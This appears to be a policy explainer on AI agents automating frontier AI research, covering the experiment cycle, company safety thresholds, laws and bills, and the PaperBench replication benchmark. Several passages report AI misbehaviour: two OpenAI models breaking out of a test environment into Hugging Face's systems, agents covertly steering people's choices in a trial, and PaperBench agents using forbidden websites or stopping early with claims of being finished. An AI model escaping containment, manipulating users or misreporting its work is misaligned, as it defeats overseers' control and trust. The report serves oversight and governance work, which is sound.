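# AI agents that carry out a laboratory's whole research cycle, as a warning trigger for governments

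## How a frontier laboratory runs experiments, and why automating them would call for a warning

A frontier laboratory is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. These companies improve their models mostly by experiment. A researcher thinks of a change to the way a model learns, tries it on a small scale, reads the result and decides what to try next. One pass through those steps is an experiment cycle. As of late 2026, AI models do much of this work, and leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they expect AI to do all of it by about 2028. Many of the companies' employees and some policy researchers want governments to prepare for that point, because AI that improves AI might advance too fast for people outside the company to notice or respond.

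### One experiment, from idea to decision

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits a frontier laboratory's research and development into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. A hypothetical example with made-up numbers shows how the phases connect.

A language model learns from an enormous collection of text, and the laboratory chooses the mixture, such as 70% web pages, 15% computer code, and 15% books and papers. A researcher suspects that more code would make the model better at problems that need several steps of reasoning, and wants to try 25%. The laboratory won't risk its next full-size model on an untested idea, so the researcher plans a trial on a model about a hundredth of the size. The trial will have three runs with the old mixture and three with the new one, each from a different random starting point, because scores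 vary slightly even between runs on the same mixture.

The next step is to change the code. The laboratory's codebase is private and very large, and colleagues know much about it that isn't written down. The change may be twenty lines, but finding where they belong takes longer than writing them, as does making sure that the program doesn't silently repeat the same files when it runs short of fresh code for training. A colleague reviews the change. The six runs then join a queue for the specialised chips on which models train, because every other team wants them too.

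By the next afternoon the team has curves to read, and they are noisy. On a reasoning test the old mixture scored 41.2, 41.5 and 42.0, and the new one 41.8, 42.1 and 43.0. The average rose by 0.7 points, but runs on the same mixture differ by up to 1.2. Scores on general knowledge fell slightly. Adding code also meant removing web pages, so the gain may come from dropping bad pages rather than from adding code. Scaling up to a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would take about a hundred times the computing power. The team decides to hold off and first run a test that needs less computing power, replacing the same web pages with books, which starts the next cycle.

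| Step | Human labour (hours) | Waiting (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea | 4 | 0 |
| Designing the trial | 2 | 0 |
| Writing and reviewing code | 8 | 3 (for the reviewer) |
| Queue for chips | 0 | 14 |
| Training runs | 1 (checking) | 7 |
| Reading the results | 4 | 1 (while tests run) |
| Deciding whether to scale up | 1 | 5 (for the meeting) |
| Total | 20 | 30 |

If AI did all 20 hours of labour instantly, the cycle would shrink from 50 hours to 30, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. If it also removed the wait for the reviewer and the meeting, 22 hours of chip time would remain, and the speed-up would be about 2.3 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit how fast the whole can go.

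Real laboratories run into the same limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) names human code review as a new bottleneck, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says computing power may matter more as other constraints are removed. Anthropic has also reported that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure to explain why companies will feel pressure to hand over the remaining human steps as well. The pace of research also depends on how many cycles run at once, and AI can run many side by side if there are enough chips.

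### Agents, tests and triggers

The AI that does this work is an agent, a model that acts over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and a web browser. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it those tools, its instructions, a memory and a way to divide work. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another. In the example, an agent would open the codebase, edit the twenty lines, submit the six runs and resume work when they finish. The scaffold would keep the agent's notes in the meantime and might split the analysis among several copies of the model.

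A test suite is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The researcher above used one to compare two mixtures, and outsiders use others to find out what agents can do. SWE-bench, a standard test suite, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report and checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, scores went from the low single digits to saturation in two years, meaning that models now score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Fixing a known bug is also a small part of the research cycle, since it doesn't involve waiting in a queue, interpreting a noisy curve or deciding what to try next.

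A milestone is a stated level of AI ability or use whose arrival somebody can test or observe. It becomes a warning trigger once a government or company attaches a response to it. For example, the milestone "an agent completes the data-mixture cycle without help" would become a trigger if the company then had to notify the government within three days. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose an arrangement of this kind. Analysts would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI.

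### The feedback argument

The argument for a trigger is that AI improves through cycles of experiments, and agents that carry out those cycles let a laboratory run more of them. The findings go into the next model, the next model makes a better agent, and the following round goes faster. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark as saying that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it". This is usually called recursive self-improvement.

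Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents that are mediocre at choosing research problems could still advance frontier AI.

It does need the rounds to keep getting faster, and they may not. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, point out that if some bottlenecks persist, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that suit AI would barely change the overall pace, as in the invented cycle above. Researchers use growth models to try to weigh the speed-up against the bottlenecks, but the measurements so far are early. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues found that progress had sped up in Anthropic's own capability figures but not in Epoch AI's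 independent ones. By November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR thought the company's internal use of AI had probably contributed.

Fist and colleagues warn that an acceleration in research could come "quickly and with limited warning", because much of the crucial information stays inside the companies. Pistillo and colleagues add that companies disclose information voluntarily and sporadically, and that each measures it differently. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion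 days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The incident suggests that even the company running the agents can be slow to see what they are doing, though it was a security failure and is not evidence about the speed of research. According to Fist and colleagues, neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose it.

### Four levels of automation

Much of the disagreement about how far automation has gone comes from people using one phrase for four different things.

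Helping with code is the most modest form of automation. The researcher asks for the twenty lines, reads them and continues with the experiment. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 and more than 90% by November. That is a large change in how programmers work, but writing and reviewing code took only eight of the fifty hours in the invented research cycle.

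To do a single task, an agent takes a goal and works out the method. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take a person two to three days. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern" at roughly this level, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still involved at least one human intervention.

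Completing a cycle is harder than doing each of its tasks, partly because errors compound. An agent that gets each of seven steps right 90% of the time, with nobody correcting it, gets all seven right only about 48% of the time. A cycle also requires judgements for which there is no answer key, such as whether a gain of 0.7 points is real. One of the closest public cases to a completed cycle is a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem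 and written the scoring rule, and having a score to improve made the problem easier than the data mixture. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Whether the project counts as a completed cycle depends on the definition, and companies and governments do not share one.

Replacing a research staff means running many cycles at once and deciding which questions get chips, which projects to drop, which findings go into the next model and when to release it. OpenAI says people still make these decisions. Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish the handover of work, of review and of decisions, and find that the handover of decisions is the least advanced. They also doubt that people who sign off on a decision have always made it themselves. In one trial they cite, participants' AI agents were covertly told to favour a particular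 option, and the participants chose it 86% of the time.

Company-wide averages make these levels hard to tell apart. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (no use of AI) to 5 (autonomous). A 4 means that AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic reports that, on this scale, Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, and is not fully autonomous in any part Anthropic measured. But 26% could mean a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in a quarter of the projects. Agents would be leading whole cycles only in the second case, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report such lines of research separately. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered "Not yet" when asked whether AI could automate AI research.

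### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day and 1,386 by November. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

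Fist and colleagues find three claims in the letter:

1. Frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research and development.
2. Doing so would pose serious risks.
3. Building the option to pace it is a good way to address those risks.

Fist and colleagues judge that the first of the letter's three claims has some empirical support, though it remains uncertain, and that the other two rest more on qualitative argument. The letter offers no specific evidence for any of them. It also words the first claim more softly than their summary does. The signers wrote that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", without the word "fully" (the full text is in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). The omission matters because Fist and colleagues use "fully automated" for a process that AI systems run entirely, replacing the research staff, and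 "automated" for any use of AI that speeds research up, which already happens every day.

The signatures deserve some weight because the signatories see the internal models and figures, and because a call for limits on their own companies' work is commercially awkward for Amodei and Pachocki. But the signatories are a minority. One count on the day of publication put them at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and DeepMind, although senior researchers were over-represented. Among the letter's critics, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought it understated the danger, while Fist and colleagues caution that slowing AI could delay medical and economic benefits.

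The request went to a government because no company wants to slow down alone and fall behind less cautious rivals. After the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By September, Pachocki was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

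Any tool for pacing AI development needs a trigger. Most of the existing data come from tests of what models can do, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that such tests may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over. The paper also proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how companies divide their spending between people and computing. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a government that needs a year to prepare would have to recognise the signs by March 2027. It would need to know which observation would show that agents can complete a laboratory's experiment cycle or replace its research staff, and whether that observation would come in time.

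## How companies and governments define an automated AI researcher

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that lists dangerous levels of AI ability and the company's planned response to each. All three policies cover the automation of AI research, but they define it so differently that a model could meet one company's threshold and be far below another's. None of the definitions depends on whether an agent can complete an experiment cycle.

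### Anthropic: from a junior researcher's job to the pace of progress

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The higher level was the ability to dramatically accelerate the scaling-up of models. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how the model might pursue unintended goals and what the company had done about that risk.

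People can at least picture a junior researcher's job. An agent that could take the data-mixture trial from first idea to final decision, and do the same for other trials, would have been able to do most of that job. It was harder to tell when a model had reached that level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that day that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By then the company had promised a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

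Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and dropped the comparison to a junior researcher from the threshold. A model would now reach the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Sabotage by a model with wide access inside the company became a separate threshold.

That separation probably explains much of the change in wording. AI R&D-4 had marked the point at which agents did enough of the work to cause harm from inside, and had also given early warning of acceleration. With sabotage covered elsewhere, Anthropic could base the research threshold on acceleration itself, which it fears could make every other danger on its list develop very quickly.

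An effect on progress was also hard to define. Some readers took "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in the overall capabilities of AI. The company also had to decide by July whether the threshold would be met if progress were steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI's help. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic decided that it would not, reasoning that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, there is a strong case for expecting the same trend to continue. The company wants to catch the moment when AI begins to improve itself at a dramatic pace, but it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

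Under version 3.4, Anthropic can cross the threshold in two ways. One is for its models to become able to fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If the staff cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would count. The test concerns what the models could do, so Anthropic would not have to dismiss anyone to meet it.

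The other is a doubling of progress, which has three parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.
2. Automation of research or engineering is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more chips or general gains in productivity.
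3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of AI progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Anthropic's example uses effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, not 18, because the gains compound. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

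Some of this wording suits a warning, because Anthropic can act on a doubling that it merely expects, and automation need only be a plausible cause. But the comparison needs a baseline from before AI contributed much, and that period is growing more distant. The July exclusion also leaves a gap. A laboratory could hand nine-tenths of its experiment cycles to agents while a chip shortage kept its models from improving any faster than before. It would not cross the threshold, because its progress would not have doubled and it would still need people for the remaining tenth. That makes sense if the only worry is runaway acceleration, but a government that wants notice before the acceleration starts would want to know about this laboratory.

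Anthropic seems aware of the problem, since it notes in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements, may be sensible. One reporting clause is already close to such a threshold. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover unreleased models if the company is "deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research". This condition depends on how Anthropic uses a model, so it could apply well before anyone detects a change in the pace of progress. But the policy does not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous".

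Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report. If Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the research threshold, it is committed to an outside review if the public version of the report leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and would see nearly everything. If Anthropic concludes that it has not crossed the threshold, outsiders review that judgement only if the company volunteers or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, asks for a review.

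Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It does not promise to stop development, but it would delay it in two cases. The first is if it could not make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained and had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. The second is if all its close competitors had strong safety measures that it had yet to match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Its reason for not promising to stop is that if one developer stops alone, the least careful developers set the pace. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thought it better to be honest about such limits than to keep promises that a company would not follow. But its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

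### OpenAI: an assistant for everyone, then a fivefold speed-up

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This level measures uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output, so a model could reach it while people still choose every experiment and read every result. OpenAI would then have to tighten security, mainly to prevent theft of the model, and a separate part of the framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment.

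The Critical level is recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". It then defines this by two indicators, either of which is enough:

- **Leading indicator:** a superhuman research-scientist agent.
- **Lagging indicator:** a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, kept up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace.

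Neither of OpenAI's indicators is quite the same as full automation. Suppose agents replaced the whole research staff and worked exactly as well and as fast as the people had. Most readers would call that fully automated research, and it would meet Anthropic's staff-replacement test if the cost was acceptable. It would not obviously meet either of OpenAI's indicators, because the agents would be neither superhuman nor five times faster. Conversely, a company could in principle reach a fivefold speed-up while people still made the important decisions.

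At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

This version of the framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, but it does not appear to have published one by early December.

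OpenAI has since shown how it handles a Critical finding, though for cybersecurity rather than research. On 7 August 2026 it determined that a coming model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. By 18 August it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards for release. The pauses were costly, but the rating was only part of the reason for them; the breach of Hugging Face also contributed. Still, the episode suggests that a Critical rating for research would lead to a partial slowdown of some weeks, and that OpenAI would decide when the safeguards were good enough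 to go on.

### Google DeepMind: any team at Google

Google DeepMind focuses more on how people might misuse such a model. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the company is concerned that misuse of models that can speed up AI progress could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set one level for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. A team is smaller than Anthropic's whole research staff, though a model that could replace any given team could presumably replace most of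 them. The acceleration level applies only after progress has sped up, whereas Anthropic can act on a doubling that it expects.

| Threshold | What it tests | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (until February 2026) | Model can do an entry-level researcher's whole job | Anthropic's executives | Written case on misalignment risks |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all research staff within five times the cost, or progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Logging of AI development, alignment checks, outside review if the public report has major redactions; delay only in certain competitive situations |
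| OpenAI, High | Impact equals a mid-career engineer assistant for every researcher | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Tighter security, report on misalignment safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent, or generational gains in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | The same | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress | Google DeepMind's own review bodies | Stronger security; safety review |
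| Google DeepMind, automation | Model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same | Still stronger security; safety review, including before large-scale internal use |

An agent that completed the whole cycle of the data-mixture trial alone would have been good evidence that Anthropic's old threshold had been met, and it might count towards OpenAI's High level. It would not by itself meet any other threshold in the table, since each requires AI that can do the work of a whole team or staff, a superhuman agent, or a measured change in the speed of progress.

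### The case against OpenAI's threshold

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, makes several complaints about the Critical level, the most serious being that it comes too late. According to the critique, if "several months" means six and research runs at a constant five times its 2024 speed, the company will have made about three years' worth of progress before the lagging indicator is met. Six months times five is two and a half years, but the objection still holds. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would have built about six generations of models by then. The leading indicator may not help much, because once an agent is better than the best human scientists, it is too late for a warning to be useful.

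Another objection in the critique is that OpenAI certifies itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyber abilities, and another looked for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. Self-improvement was the only one of the three tracked categories that no outside organisation tested. The objection seems fair, and it partly applies to Anthropic, which also decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has written down conditions under which outsiders must check its reasoning.

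OpenAI also does not say what makes an improvement "generational", how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, how many months are "several" or what a superhuman research scientist can do. According to the critique, measurement error might hide a fivefold acceleration, because Epoch AI's estimate of how long training algorithms take to double in efficiency ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

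That example doesn't quite work. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 3.2, so a true fivefold speed-up would fall outside it. A doubling would fit comfortably inside, which makes this a better argument against Anthropic's threshold than against OpenAI's. The critique praises Anthropic for choosing a factor of two instead of five, but there is a trade-off here: a lower factor gives earlier warning and is harder to distinguish from noise. (Uncertainty about the usual rate is also not the same as uncertainty about a change in it. A company that measures its own models the same way every time could probably detect a smaller change than these figures suggest.)

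The response to a Critical finding is also vague. Another online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards that would allow work to resume. OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and determine, again by its own judgement, that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

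The critique's suggested fix is a halt when an independent body determines that models have reached a time horizon of two months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher might need to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, though the critique concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary. The proposal would replace "superhuman" with a figure that people outside OpenAI could check. It would still only test what models can do on a set of tasks, so it would not show whether OpenAI's agents were running its research.

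OpenAI has conceded part of the argument about self-certification. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" on frontier risks and that independent verification should replace this system. He also asked governments to develop common ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and to agree when development should slow or stop. He added that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

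### What existing laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and to send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk by its outcome, such as mass casualties or very large financial damage, and by particular routes to it, such as help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A company whose agents had taken over its research would therefore have nothing specific to report unless it also judged that one of these disasters had become more likely. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

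The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, likewise found that the early transparency laws do not focus on indicators of research automation.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when they look for serious risks. The four risks that every signatory must assess are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies therefore consider research automation as part of assessing other risks, and the Code sets no level or response for it.

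OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both California's law and the EU Code, so the document is one sign of what those rules demand in practice. It lists the same four risks and leaves out self-improvement. It defines loss of control as an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, or autonomous conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. An agent that followed instructions while running all of a laboratory's experiments would not meet that definition. OpenAI keeps its self-improvement levels in the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond its legal obligations and which it can rewrite.

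National governments have so far mostly tested models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both evaluate abilities related to autonomous AI research, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, but neither institute's tests trigger a legal duty. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could check whether a company had crossed its own research threshold if they had enough access and the check was part of their job.

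### Bills and proposals

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan bill from August 2026, is the measure that deals most directly with research automation. Its sponsors, Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, want the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can develop later AI models by themselves. Whitesides's office says the bill responds to the employees' letter of July and would let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, including how they calculated them. Those figures could fill the biggest gap in the public evidence. But MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes this provision as applying to developers that take part in government testing agreements, so other companies might not have to provide any figures. The bill is mainly for monitoring and would not require the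 government to respond if an AI system completed a research cycle.

In September, *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. The ban's scope would depend heavily on how the bill defined "self-improving". If the term covers any AI that helps to build the next model, Anthropic's everyday programming would be illegal. If it covers only systems that work with no human involvement, a company could comply by having one employee approve each experiment. A group of international scientists has proposed a red line with the same problem, under which no AI system could improve itself without explicit human approval.

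Three broader bills, SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER, were before Congress or in draft by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company can use an automated researcher internally without releasing it, so this requirement would catch one only if the regulator's evaluations also covered models in internal use.

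There is little agreement on what should replace the companies' own thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology launched its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* in August to identify workable ones. The initiative starts from the view that such systems need a new kind of oversight but that there is "no consensus on what that should look like". Researchers who have made proposals differ mainly in whether they ask for information or for action.

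CSET proposes indicators for policymakers to watch and more transparency from companies about how far automation has gone. Chan and colleagues propose more specific metrics in a March 2026 paper. Besides researchers' time and companies' spending, they would track whether AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, whether human oversight keeps pace, and how often AI systems try to subvert their instructions. They want companies and independent organisations to begin collecting these figures, with support from governments. The metrics could show that people had stopped designing experiments or checking results, which is close to observing a completed research cycle. But a government would still have to choose the value at which it acts.

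Of these three groups, only Fist and colleagues link a threshold to a government response. In their report for the Institute for Progress, the government would respond by encouraging the company to redirect its chips and staff. To make a completed research cycle a trigger, the analysts who set the thresholds would have to choose it and define it tightly enough that a routine data-mixture test did not set it off every week, perhaps by counting only cycles whose results go into the next frontier model. They would also need companies to report these cycles. Anthropic's rule on large-scale autonomous research is the nearest existing model for that reporting duty, but for now Anthropic decides when the rule applies.

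## Tests that ask agents to replicate published papers

Replication tests check whether an agent can do research by giving it a published study and asking it to rebuild the experiments and get matching results. They cover several steps of the experiment cycle at once, and graders can check the agent's work against the published results. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), built by a team at OpenAI, is the best-known test of this kind. The team suggested it as a measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI later listed a ten-paper version among the self-improvement tests in its safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex.

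The main reported score on PaperBench was 21% when the test came out in April 2025, and a new model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 93% on a different version of the test in August 2026. Progress looks much slower when measured only on the version that requires agents to run their experiments.

### How PaperBench works

PaperBench consists of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, all among the few that the conference selected for talks or special mention. The agent gets the paper, some clarifications from its authors, a computer with one specialised chip, and internet access. It may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the logs for forbidden websites and found that agents had used them in 10 of 646 runs, which then scored zero.

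The agent has to write all the code from scratch, including one script that runs every experiment. When it finishes, the testers copy its work to a fresh machine and run the script there. Only output from this run counts as a result, which makes it harder for the agent to pass off numbers copied from the paper as its own.

For marking, the team wrote a rubric for each paper together with one of the paper's authors. The agent never sees it. The rubric is a tree: the main contributions of the paper divide into parts, and the parts divide into smaller requirements, until each item is something an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these items, each marked pass or fail, and they come in three types:

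- Code items ask whether the agent's code appears to implement some part of the method correctly.
- Execution items ask whether that part ran successfully on the fresh machine.
- Result items ask whether the outcome agrees with the paper.

There are 3,674 code items, 4,076 execution items and only 566 result items, about 7% of the total. (Items carry different weights, so results can count for more or less than 7% of the marks on a given paper.)

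A human expert needs tens of hours to mark one attempt, so an AI model does the marking. To check it, human graders marked attempts at five papers. OpenAI's o3-mini, the model chosen as judge, scored 0.83 on F1, a measure of agreement with the human graders. A perfect score is 1, and random marking scored 0.49. The judge was most reliable on result items, at 0.94, and least reliable on code items, at 0.72.

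### How the marks add up

Each item and branch of the tree has a weight that reflects its importance. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the overall score at the top of the tree is calculated the same way.

Suppose a laboratory had published the data-mixture study described earlier, with the headline claim that training on 25% code instead of 15% makes a model better at reasoning. A very small rubric, with invented weights, might look like this:

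| Branch (weight) | Item | Type | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (2) | Code mixes the data in both proportions | Code | 1 | Pass |
| | All six models finish training | Execution | 1 | Pass |
| Reasoning test (2) | Code runs the test correctly | Code | 1 | Pass |
| | Scores exist for all six models | Execution | 1 | Pass |
| | The new mixture scores higher | Result | 2 | Fail |
| General knowledge test (1) | Code runs the test correctly | Code | 1 | Pass |
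| | Scores exist for all six models | Execution | 1 | Pass |
| | The new mixture scores slightly lower | Result | 2 | Pass |

The training branch scores 100%, the reasoning branch 50% (2 of its 4 points), and the knowledge branch 100%. The replication score is (2 × 100 + 2 × 50 + 1 × 100) ÷ 5 = 80%. The agent gets this high score even though its models did not show the improvement that the paper is about.

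If the agent had written the same code but never run it, the three branches would score 50%, 25% and 25%, and the total would be 35%.

Starace and colleagues gave partial credit so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. This is sensible for tracking progress, but an average score of 80% could come from an agent that fully replicated most of the papers or from one that fully replicated none.

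### The first results, and how people did

The main experiment of April 2025 used one simple scaffold for every model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 21.0% after up to 12 hours on each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. Nearly all of the marks came from writing code. Claude earned 35.4% of the marks available for code, 1.8% for execution and 0.7% for results. On the fresh machine, the agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes, which is very little time for a whole paper's experiments. Most of the models stopped early, claiming they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When a second scaffold kept o1 from stopping early, it scored 24.4%, more than Claude scored in either scaffold.

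For comparison, the team recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, and allowed them to use AI assistants. They made three separate attempts at each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers where the work reached 48 hours, including time when experiments ran unattended, the best attempts averaged 41.4%. o1 scored 26.6% on the same three papers. Claude's 21.0% is not a fair comparison because it covers all 20 papers. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

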